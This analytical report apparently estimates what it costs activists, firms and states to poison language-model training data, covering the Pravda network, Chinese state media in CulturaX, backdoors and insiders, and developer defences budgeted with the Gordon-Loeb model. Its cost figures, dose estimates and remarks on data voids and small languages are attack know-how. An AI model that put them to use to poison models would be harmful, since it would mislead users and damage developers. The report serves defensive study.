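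Platforms make poisoning harder. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements in detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and were blocking 23 million views of spam a day. But Reddit had taken no action against r/poisonai, which it regards as satire. It might reasonably judge a joke about rabies differently from a covert advertisement for hormones, even though a crawler would collect both. The ban on r/biohackers affected ordinary members who wanted to discuss peptides as well as the companies behind the campaign.

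### Protest, self-defence or sabotage

Activists make two arguments for data poisoning. The simpler one is that artists and writers are protecting their own work. Thomson, an Australian media researcher, suggests seeing data poisoning as "an innovative solution" to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. *Nightshade*'s developers add that companies have little reason to respect requests not to scrape if they can ignore them without penalty. A company that fears poisoned images has some reason to respect such requests or pay for a licence.

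The term "self-defence" describes Nightshade fairly well, because artists alter their own pictures and the poison affects only companies that take them. It describes Poison Fountain less well, because that project's stated aim is to damage AI systems in general, and an insider described it to The Register as a weapon.

In Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), three Monash University academics make the broader defence that poisoning is a form of political protest. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with workers' sabotage of machinery during labour disputes. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal. They argue that poisoning could be justified on the same grounds if governments allow AI companies to violate privacy and copyright or to put large numbers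 of people out of work.

The comparison with Rawls is weak because he required civil disobedience to be public and expected protesters to accept the legal consequences as a sign of respect for the law. Anonymous, hidden poisoning meets neither condition. A website owner who announces that the site serves false text to AI crawlers comes closer to meeting them. The legal consequences are uncertain. The academics say that US and British laws on computer misuse might apply, and that interfering with a model would probably breach a company's terms of service.

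Their article also raises what may be the strongest objection: people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model might keep its users and give them worse answers, including to questions about their health. That would add to the harm that the protesters oppose. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish blog post on digital culture, likewise doubts that such manipulation counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

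The harm to other people depends on what the activist plants. Gibberish that appears only when a chatbot reads the activist's own pages does little, but false statements presented as facts could mislead any user who asks about the subject, and the activist can't choose which users those will be.

The damage may also fall on the wrong developers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their data sources and filtering tools, which gives attackers more information. They also warn that poison could more easily saturate languages with less text on the web, putting people who build models for those languages at greater risk. A large company can pay for licensed data and keep its filters secret, but a university team that trains on FineWeb has to use the text in that dataset.

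Both the defence and the objection assume that poisoning works. With a 3% chance of success, an activist is unlikely to damage a company or hurt its users, and most of the effect probably comes from publicity. Tens of thousands of people have joined a group that makes fun of AI, and newspapers in several countries have covered it. An activist may consider that worth a few hours' work, even if the poisoning never affects a model.

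## What states can achieve

Publishing a poisoned page costs about $0.14, so a state gains little by funding one more attack that an individual could afford. In RAND's tiers, a state has $10 million to $1 billion for one operation, at least 100 people, and a year or more. It can therefore publish in large volumes and many languages, wait for results, run trials on its own models, use insiders, and keep trying after repeated failures. Some states also control a national press, which no firm or activist does.

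### The Pravda network

The most cited case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically copy and translate pro-Kremlin material. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains. Its researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled the result up to 20,273 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because a single Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample. It may well be too low, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published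 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

Few people read the Pravda network's websites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the sites had no search function and often didn't scroll properly. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were most likely aimed at software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It also suggested two other motives, saturating the web and making claims feel familiar by repeating them in many places. A contractor paid by the article might also build a similar network, so the intention to poison training data is plausible but unproven.

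### Why two audits disagreed

In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test and found that chatbots repeated the claims in 5% of answers (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

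| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Test material | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim was true, one third trying to produce misinformation | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
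| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

Prompt wording probably explains much of the gap. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have had to do so about 48% of the time to reach the published total, which is believable for prompts designed to mislead. Scoring also contributes, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a warning.

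But wording can't be the whole explanation. When NewsGuard asked the neutral question of whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes. The two teams also tested different chatbots, and companies had time to respond to the first audit before the second. NewsGuard didn't publish its results by chatbot, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed.

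Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 responses that linked to Pravda sites answered narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three broad questions, which were on subjects mainstream media had covered well. The team argues that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of question.

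That is good evidence against a broad effect, but weaker evidence about intent. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy everything, whether or not other media have covered it. For an assessor, the motive matters less than where false claims get through, and both audits are consistent with obscure subjects being the easiest targets.

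Neither audit separated the effects of training from those of live search. The chatbot answers about the effigy cited Pravda articles, including one dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, which suggests that the chatbots used live search. In the later study, only four of the 21 false answers cited Pravda links as support, and Gemini, which gave the most false answers, never linked to the network. The other 17 false answers could have come from other websites, training or hallucination. So neither 33% nor 5% is a success rate for poisoning training data.

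### What the 2026 audits found

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl, a web archive used as training data, held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Even 40,000 pages may be too few to shift belief in any one claim by much. If 7% pass the filters, the central rate used earlier, 2,800 reach a training set. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims across the network. Spread evenly, that is about 14 pages per claim, far fewer than the 500 to 10,000 documents estimated for an 11-point shift in belief. Removing duplicates would cut the number further. A general sympathy for Russia's position would get more support, because most of the 2,800 pages would express it.

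The crawl figures also suggest that volume has diminishing returns. If the English site published as quickly as the US one, it produced about 630,000 articles in the year, and Common Crawl archived about 6% of them. The earlier estimates assumed that a crawler visits half of an attacker's pages, so that an attacker has to publish 29 pages for each one that reaches a model. At 6%, a network like this has to publish about 230.

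DFRLab then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised propaganda, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The test couldn't cover most Pravda pages, because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

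DFRLab describes training data as already "compromised". That is fair about what the archive contains, but a model can memorise an article without treating its claims as true. Nobody has yet shown that Pravda pages changed what a released model treats as true.

Publishing in volume can also provoke a defence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers gave Russian-language data extra filtering, and cites the Pravda network as a reason. NewsGuard points out that blocking domains has limits, because the network keeps adding new ones and its claims also appear on the sites it copies.

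### What a controlled press adds

The best evidence that a state can influence a model through training data concerns China's domestic media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared articles that the Chinese government had scripted or approved with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%.

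The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on more Chinese text, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The model had seen little Chinese before, and the articles were concentrated late in its training, so the 6,400 figure doesn't apply to an attacker whose pages are scattered through trillions of tokens.

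Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. They report similar results for newer models. The difference could partly reflect what ordinary Chinese writers say. Still, the matching text, training experiment and commercial tests together are stronger evidence about training than any audit of the Pravda network.

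This shows what a state could do on purpose, though it is probably not data poisoning as defined here, because the researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official outlets would miss the rest.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb datasets for pages from state media outlets' own websites and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese data. The earlier count gives a similar share, since 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that counting official sites alone misses most of the state's text.

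DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the Pravda network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. An editor who relies on a linked article may repeat its claims on Wikipedia, which many developers trust, even though the link itself doesn't copy the article's text.

Censorship also helps a state by removing text that would contradict the official account. Independent publishers can unintentionally produce a similar effect by blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues found that, in English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. (These figures use 2025 ratings for every year; with 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) All state media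 together still supplied only about 0.2% of the English pages.

### Why small languages are cheaper

Graf and colleagues warn about languages with little text online, where a fixed number of pages makes up a larger share of the collection and fewer independent pages contradict them.

State media already supply a large share of the pages in some small languages. Li and colleagues found that they supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% of the Russian. Somewhat more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from government-controlled outlets. State media also supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, but these all came from editorially independent broadcasters, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda.

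The example below compares what it would take to supply 1% of the text in a large language and a small one. The large one is the Chinese part of CulturaX. The small one is hypothetical and has 100,000 pages, the minimum Li and colleagues required to include a language. Both columns use the earlier central values of 29 published pages for each one that gets into the dataset and $0.14 per page.

| | Large language | Small language |
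|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 189 million (measured) | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Documents needed for 1% | 1.9 million | 1,000 |
| Pages to publish (inferred) | 55 million | 29,000 |
| Cost (inferred) | $7.7 million | $4,100 |

Poisoning the same share of text costs about 1,900 times as much in the large language. An individual could afford the attack on the small language, so it doesn't require a state, although a state is more likely to want it. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, the small language is no longer much cheaper to attack, though it still has less clean text to counteract the poison.

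Poisoning a language with little text also brings a smaller gain, because such a language usually has fewer speakers, and many of them may use a chatbot in a larger language. The effect may also not spread far to other languages. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, it spread most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese used in training. The attack makes most sense for a government that wants to influence one particular population, such as a minority at home or the people of a neighbouring country.

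### Trial runs and insiders

A state can afford to test its poison before publishing it. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on 52 billion tokens in about nine hours using four machines. Assuming eight GPUs per machine and $2 per GPU-hour, that cost about $580. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a model with 13 billion parameters on the reference case's 10 trillion tokens would cost about 1,900 times as much, or $1.1 million.

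No individual and few firms would spend that on a rehearsal. The rehearsal would answer questions that published research has not settled, such as whether poisoning can shift a model's beliefs at this scale and whether the shift survives a typical round of post-training. As with smaller trials, the attacker would still have some uncertainty about the target company's own filters and post-training.

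An insider, such as an employee or contractor who can add examples to post-training data, needs tens to a few hundred of them and doesn't depend on crawlers, web filters or survival through midtraining. If only two steps of the earlier chain remain, that the effect forms (50% to 95%) and that it reaches users (10% to 90%), the chance of success is 5% to 86%. The geometric mean is about 21%, compared with 3% for a simple backdoor planted through the web.

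Assuming that recruiting the insider costs $1 million, each success costs about $5 million on average. If planting a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command takes 50,000 short documents, the web pages would cost $200,000 to $1.6 million. Even at a 3% chance of success, which is generous for such a complex behaviour, each success would cost $7 million to $54 million. The insider estimate excludes the risk that the company catches the person, a risk that a state can tolerate better than a firm can.

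### The state estimate

The estimate below is for a state that wants to shift answers about a well-known subject in the reference case. It uses the firm's central dose, which is 3,000 pages if the effect depends on the number of documents and 100,000 (0.001% of the training data) if it depends on their share. The ranges assume that the state publishes between 29 and 230 pages for each one included in the training data, with the higher figure inferred from the Pravda network. The fixed cost covers one full rehearsal and 100 people for a year at $20 an hour, the bottom of RAND's range for staff.

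| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pages to publish per subject (inferred) | 87,000 to 690,000 | 2.9 million to 23 million |
| Publishing cost per subject (inferred) | $12,000 to $97,000 | $410,000 to $3.2 million |
| Staff and rehearsal (assumed) | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Total for one subject | $5.1 million to $5.2 million | $5.5 million to $8.3 million |
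| Total for 100 subjects | $6.3 million to $15 million | $46 million to $330 million |

If a state targets one subject, the dispute over whether poisoning requires a fixed number of pages or a fixed share of the training data hardly affects its budget, because staff cost more than pages either way. The dispute matters more for a broad campaign. At the top of the range, 100 subjects would take 2.3 billion pages, which is more than Common Crawl captures in a month and too many to go unnoticed, whatever the budget.

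Spending more doesn't fix the low chance of success. The central estimate for a belief attack is 1%, within a range of 0.03% to 31%. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the method works at all, so attacks on different subjects can't be treated as independent 1% chances. If they could, a campaign on 100 subjects would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the true figure is 0.03%, that chance is only 3%, and if it is 31%, about 31 of the 100 attacks would succeed. A rehearsal to test whether the method works may therefore be worth more to a state than another million pages.

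### Other uses of the same money

Ordinary propaganda looks cheaper than data poisoning. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) describes a fabricated video from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, that imitated Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau. The video drew 4 million views across 4,300 posts. If we assume that making and promoting it cost $100,000 and that one view in a thousand changed somebody's opinion, each changed opinion would have cost $25.

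In the high case for reach, each success in the poisoning campaign changes 26,000 answers a year. If the state targets 100 subjects with a 1% chance of success on each, it can expect 26,000 changed answers in total. Each changed answer costs $240 to $570 if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, and $1,800 to $13,000 if it depends on their share of the training data. A changed answer is also worth less than a changed opinion, since the user may not believe it. View counts can include bots, but bots would have to inflate them about tenfold to close even the smaller gap.

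A state that wants secrets or control of computers could also try to break into the AI developer itself. RAND drew up its budgets for the theft of AI companies' research, so the same money could pay for the attempt. If the theft succeeds, the state knows within months what it obtained. Someone with access to the developer's systems could also alter the training data without going through the web. Poisoning through web pages is more attractive when the state can't get in, or when being identified would be worse for it than failing.

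The comparison changes if the propaganda already exists, just as it changes for firms that publish marketing pages anyway. The Pravda network reposts material that Russian outlets have already produced. A government that runs a national press pays for such material regardless, so even a 1% chance of success may justify some effort to get it crawled.

### Goals that need a state

Four goals seem out of reach for anyone smaller than a state. One is changing models' answers about a famous subject in a major language, which would cost $5 million or more, including a rehearsal, if the effect depends on the share of text that is poisoned. A very rich firm could pay that, but would risk lawsuits over millions of deceptive pages. Another is targeting dozens of subjects at once and accepting that most attempts will fail. A third is developing a complex backdoor through repeated full-scale trials and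 then waiting years to use it. The last is slanting a whole language's coverage of its speakers' government, which depends more on controlling the press for many years than on money.

General sabotage remains impractical even for a state. Poisoning 0.1% of the reference case takes 10 million documents, and publishing enough pages would cost $41 million to $320 million, which is within RAND's range. But at a 7% pass rate, crawlers would first have to collect about 140 million of the state's pages, nearly 7% of a monthly Common Crawl archive, and developers would have a good chance of noticing them before training began.

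## How much a developer should spend on data provenance

Developers can record what text they collect, refuse some of it, and prepare to remove any that turns out to be poisoned, but they can't stop strangers from publishing it. How much they should spend on these measures depends on the size and probability of the possible loss. Both are poorly known, so any sensible budget is a range.

### What a successful attack would cost

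Nobody seems to have published what a poisoned model cost its developer, which is unsurprising given how few cases are confirmed. The table lists the possible losses and the nearest published figures.

| Loss | Nearest published figure | Estimate for the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | None | $40,000 for 400 hours of skilled work (assumed) |
| Removing the behaviour | 5.4 points lost on a knowledge test in one small experiment (measured) | Unknown |
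| Retraining | Nine hours on four machines for a 1.3-billion-parameter model (measured) | $1.1 million for 13 billion parameters, $34 million for 400 billion (inferred) |
| Withdrawn product | None | One day's sales for each day offline (assumed) |
| Harm to users | None | Unknown |
| Lost trust | None | Unknown |

The retraining figures are scaled up from the largest run by Graf and colleagues, using the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour. They cover only computing, and a delay of several weeks might cost a large company more than the computing.

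The figure for removal comes from Xu and colleagues, who tried 17 ways of fine-tuning a backdoor out of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Nine worked, and the least damaging of those lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test by 5.4 percentage points. An unpoisoned copy of the model lost about as much under the same treatment, so the fine-tuning caused the drop, not the poison. Xu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and base no claims on it.

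Older figures for ordinary security breaches give a rough sense of scale. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) cites a 2001 survey in which organisations that estimated their losses reported an average of over $2 million.

The examples below assume that a successful attack costs a small developer $2 million, about half of it for retraining, and a large developer $100 million, including $60 million from a two-month withdrawal of a product that earns $1 million a day. Many successful attacks would cost far less. A backdoor that spoils answers only on its owner's website might cost the developer almost nothing.

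### What each measure stops and misses

Carlini et al. and Graf et al. propose defences, as does *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance gives no costs, so the prices here are assumptions, including $100 an hour for skilled work.

A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Rejecting files whose hashes don't match stops the attack on lapsed domains, but it also throws away good data. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in CC-3M, a dataset from 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably resized or re-encoded most of those that didn't match.

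Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had always included hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Checking hashes takes little computing, at least for text. At four bytes per token, the reference case is about 40 terabytes, which a single processor core could hash in a day.

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed, not that its contents are true. If an attacker poisons a page before the crawler copies it, the hash will match the poisoned version. Content credentials, which are signed labels that record a file's origin and edits, have a similar limit. According to the NSA guidance, they help to establish where something came from, but not whether it is "true".

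Randomised or delayed snapshots protect crowd-edited sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can currently predict when the copying software will reach an article. Volunteers on English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 90% of them would be safe from a randomly timed bad edit (1 − 2.5/24). Wikimedia could also hold each copy back and apply the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Lengthening that wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

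Both methods work less well for articles that few people watch, languages with few moderators, and edits too subtle for a reader to notice. Only Wikimedia can change its schedule, but a developer can get much of the benefit without that change. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer who trains months later can drop edits that volunteers have since reverted. That might take a week of skilled work and cost $4,000.

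**Source and date records.** Common Crawl has no editors and no agreed clean version, so neither hashes nor delays can establish that a page was sound when it was collected. Developers can still keep each page's address, collection date and hash attached to its text through every later stage. At 200 bytes per document, the records for the reference case total 2 terabytes and cost about $40 a month to store at $0.02 per gigabyte. Nearly all the expense is staff time, because staff have to make sure that every program that merges, splits or rewrites documents passes the records on.

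The NSA guidance recommends a signed database in which staff can add entries but can't change past ones. Developers should check its certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. This guards against an insider who changes stored data, but not against poison that was already in a page when the crawler downloaded it.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments during extraction or filtering them more strictly. Removing them would almost eliminate poisoning through comments and leave most pages unchanged. The main loss would be on discussion sites, where the comments are often the useful part, so a developer might exempt well-moderated forums. Neither measure would affect attackers who publish on their own websites.

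A developer can compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as higher risk. An attacker who posts early and waits will get past this check. The check also can't assess pages with no earlier copy, and a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive were new. Carlini and colleagues add that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest page may change between visits, so false alarms would be common. The developer also has to store and process several crawls instead of one.

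**Limits on unknown sources.** Graf and colleagues would flag or downweight pages that accept posts without a login. By their counts, these are only about 0.8% of crawled pages, so a developer could exclude them all and lose little. A cap on documents from each new website would affect attackers who run their own sites. In the earlier estimate, a lone person needed eight sites and about $1,000 to get 250 documents into the training data. If the developer accepted at most ten documents from any new site, the attack would take 25 sites and about $3,400. A cap of one would raise the cost to $34,000, but it would also discard nearly everything on legitimate new sites.

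The NSA guidance also suggests trusting content only when it appears on many different websites. That would stop a lone attacker with eight sites but do little against the Pravda network, which republishes the same articles across more than a hundred domains. It would also exclude accurate information that only one specialist has published. The guidance advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. Few developers can follow that advice completely, because the open models they build on were trained on web data.

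Developers can use logs of which data entered which checkpoint to identify the saved copies of a model that date from before the poison, though the logs don't prevent poisoning. A checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 200 gigabytes with everything needed to resume training, so keeping 100 checkpoints costs about $400 a month.

### The Gordon-Loeb ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's model is the usual starting point for deciding how much to spend on protecting information. It has the following variables:

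- λ is the loss if an attack succeeds.
- *t* is the probability that somebody attacks.
- *v* is the probability that the attack succeeds without extra security.
- *L* = *t*λ, so *vL* is the expected loss without extra security.
- *z* is the amount spent on extra security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The firm chooses *z* to maximise

expected net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

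Under the model's assumptions, each extra dollar reduces the risk less than the one before, and no finite sum removes it completely. The model covers one threat over one period. There are no fixed costs, and the firm's spending doesn't affect how often people attack. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result.

Gordon and Loeb proved their ceiling for two families of *S*. In one, every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk:

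*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* × e^(−*kz*)

Here *k* measures how effective the spending is. The firm should stop when another dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If *y* = *kvL*, which is the expected loss that the first dollar prevents, the best amount to spend is

*z* / (*vL*) = ln(*y*) / *y*

This share peaks at 1/e (36.8%) when *y* = e (about 2.72). The table shows the formula's results for an expected loss of $1 million.

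| Expected loss that the first dollar prevents | Best spending, as a share of expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% | $0 |
| $1.50 | 27% | $270,000 |
| $2.72 | 36.8% | $368,000 |
| $10 | 23% | $230,000 |
| $100 | 4.6% | $46,000 |

The right amount to spend may therefore be less than the ceiling. A small amount of a very effective measure is enough, and a measure isn't worth buying at all if the first dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of loss.

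If the large developer has a 1% chance of losing $100 million in a year, its expected annual loss is $1 million. The ceiling on its provenance spending is then about $368,000, which would pay for about 3,700 hours of skilled work.

### How uncertainty moves the budget

The 1% could come from one serious attack every three years with a 3% chance of success, the middle value given earlier for a simple backdoor. Nobody has measured how often serious attacks happen, and the earlier range for the chance of success was 0.13% to 58%. At one attack every three years, that range gives a ceiling between $16,000 and $7 million.

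A developer should use the average of such a range rather than its middle value. Suppose that 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely. Their average is 3.7%, so the expected loss is $3.7 million and the spending ceiling is about $1.4 million, nearly four times the ceiling for the middle value. Most of that average comes from the 10% figure, even though it is probably wrong. The developer's first spending may be best used to find out whether it is wrong, for instance with the harmless test backdoors described earlier.

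The ceiling also has known exceptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered cases in which some sum *b* removes the risk entirely:

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*h*

The highest share worth spending is then ((*h* − 1)/*h*)^(*h* − 1). It approaches 50% as *h* falls to 2, and Willemson showed that a slightly altered version meets all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Relaxing a smoothness assumption lets *h* fall towards 1, where the share approaches 100%. This limit is relevant to a measure that closes one route completely at a known price, as removing all comments might. Willemson credits earlier counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that each dollar helps less than the last.

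Fixed costs can also raise the limit. If a provenance system costs $200,000 to set up and the expected loss is $1 million, the limit rises by 20 percentage points, provided the system is still worth having. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a company that might not survive a loss would reasonably pay more than the average loss would justify. They also exclude risks that several sets of information share. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) addresses another simplification by allowing for attacks that arrive in bursts. The calculation also omits benefits to other developers who use the same data.

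In Gordon and Loeb's example with a potential loss of $400,000, extra security was worth buying only if the chance of a successful attack was between about 10% and 70%. Above 70%, protection cost more than it saved. Unmoderated comment sections may likewise be so easy to poison that cleaning them costs more than it saves, in which case a developer should drop them from the training data.

### Why a higher price deters few attackers

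Spending on provenance can also deter attackers, an effect that Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out. If an attack costs $100 and has a 3% chance of bringing in $1 million, the attacker's expected revenue is $30,000. Raising the cost of the attack a hundredfold, to $10,000, would still leave an expected profit of $20,000. The developer would have to raise the cost 300-fold, to $30,000, to eliminate the expected profit.

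The same increase would deter an attacker who stood to gain only $5,000, because the expected return would be $150. Higher costs therefore discourage most brand promotion but not a thief who wants access to a large company. They may not discourage activists either, unless the cost exceeds what they can afford.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied the choice between prevention and repair more formally. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Here the defender first pays for some rate of finding flaws and some rate of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw, and gives up if

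discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (gain per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of effort

The two rates multiply, so a defender can discourage attacks by improving either one. In the worked example, the attacker gains 4 units for each unit of time that a flaw remains usable. When a unit of effort costs 0.125, the defender should spend only on faster repair. The average time under attack is then 0.30 and the total cost is 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can improve only discovery. Deterring the attacker becomes the best plan once a unit of effort costs 0.6, or 15% of the attacker's gain.

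The $100 attack is far below that threshold. Its cost is 0.01% of the prize, and a hundredfold increase would raise it only to 1%. With these ratios in place of the example's, the model gives a 98% chance of a break-in before the increase and 84% after it (inferred). In both cases, all extra spending should go to repair. Applying the model to this attack is only approximate, because the model's costs and gains are rates and its other values are illustrative.

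In this model, discovery is a poor investment against cheap attacks because the attacker can respond by searching harder. Someone poisoning training data can similarly respond to a filter by placing more documents. But placing more documents doesn't help if the developer has closed the route, for example by removing comments from the training data. The result is therefore a weaker argument against removing comments than against buying a slightly better filter.

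The model covers flaws in AI systems generally and assumes that the attacker can see the defences, which a stranger poisoning web pages usually can't. It also assumes that the defender can pay for faster repair, but for a poisoned AI model that depends on whether the developer can find the poison and on when it entered training.

### Removing a known source

A developer first has to learn that its model has been poisoned. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 pieces of text from a model whose backdoor always worked and searched them for any of 1,000 planted phrases. They found none, even after changing the sampling settings. More sophisticated detection might work, but for now the first warning may well come from a customer or an outside researcher.

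Source records make that first warning much more useful. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents across ten websites, and each report identifies one of them at random, so some reports repeat documents the developer has already removed. By a formula in Majumdar and Chavan's paper, the developer needs about 1,525 reports to clear all 250 documents by removing only the one reported each time, but about 29 by removing the whole website it came from.

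Removing the poisoned documents cleans the dataset, but the existing model has already learned from them. To roll back the model, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the poison and trains again without it. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average 1/251, or about 0.4%, of the way through the run. Xu and colleagues conclude that rolling back to before that point amounts to retraining from scratch. If all the poison is in one known part of the data, rollback is cheap and removes the poison's effect completely.

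The table shows the computing cost of each case, assuming that midtraining uses 1.7% as many tokens as pretraining, as it did for Olmo 3. All figures are inferred and exclude the cost of repeating post-training.

| Where the poison is | Share of the run to repeat | Cost for 13 billion parameters | Cost for 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered through pretraining | 99.6% | $1.1 million | $34 million |
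| Only in the last tenth of pretraining | 10% | $110,000 | $3.4 million |
| Only in midtraining | 1.7% | $19,000 | $570,000 |
| Only in post-training | None | Nothing beyond post-training | Nothing beyond post-training |

Ordinary web poison will usually fall in the first row, because developers shuffle their data. They could keep all unfamiliar sources in one part of the training run to make rollback cheaper. But the earlier experiments with late training data suggest that the poison might have more effect if that part came late.

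With good records, the developer may still avoid retraining in the first case. Once staff have the poisoned documents, they can find the trigger in them and train the model to respond to it normally. This kind of correction nearly removed a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' test. The developer would then have to test the repair many times, because the model's answers vary and one good answer proves little. Majumdar and Chavan also warn that later updates can undo a repair, so the tests have to continue.

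For a large developer, the time that provenance records save probably matters more than the computing they save. If a model brings in $1 million of sales a day and has a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, records that cost $100,000 a year break even on average if they would shorten the model's withdrawal by ten days.

### A spending plan

The plan below starts with cheap records and recovery, then adds measures that keep poison out. The small developer has a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million, which gives a spending ceiling of about $7,400. The large developer's ceiling is $368,000. All costs are first-year assumptions, and later years should cost less.

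| Order | Measure | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check hashes of downloaded datasets and models | $800 | $10,000 |
| 2 | Keep the source and date with every document | $1,600 | $80,000 |
| 3 | Log the data behind each checkpoint, and keep a checkpoint from every stage | $1,600 | $40,000 |
| 4 | Practise tracing and removing a harmless planted source | $800 | $50,000 |
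| 5 | Treat comments separately and limit unknown sites | $1,600 | $70,000 |
| 6 | Keep a signed, append-only record of post-training data | – | $60,000 |
| 7 | Compare page versions | – | $50,000 |
| | **Total** | **$6,400** | **$360,000** |

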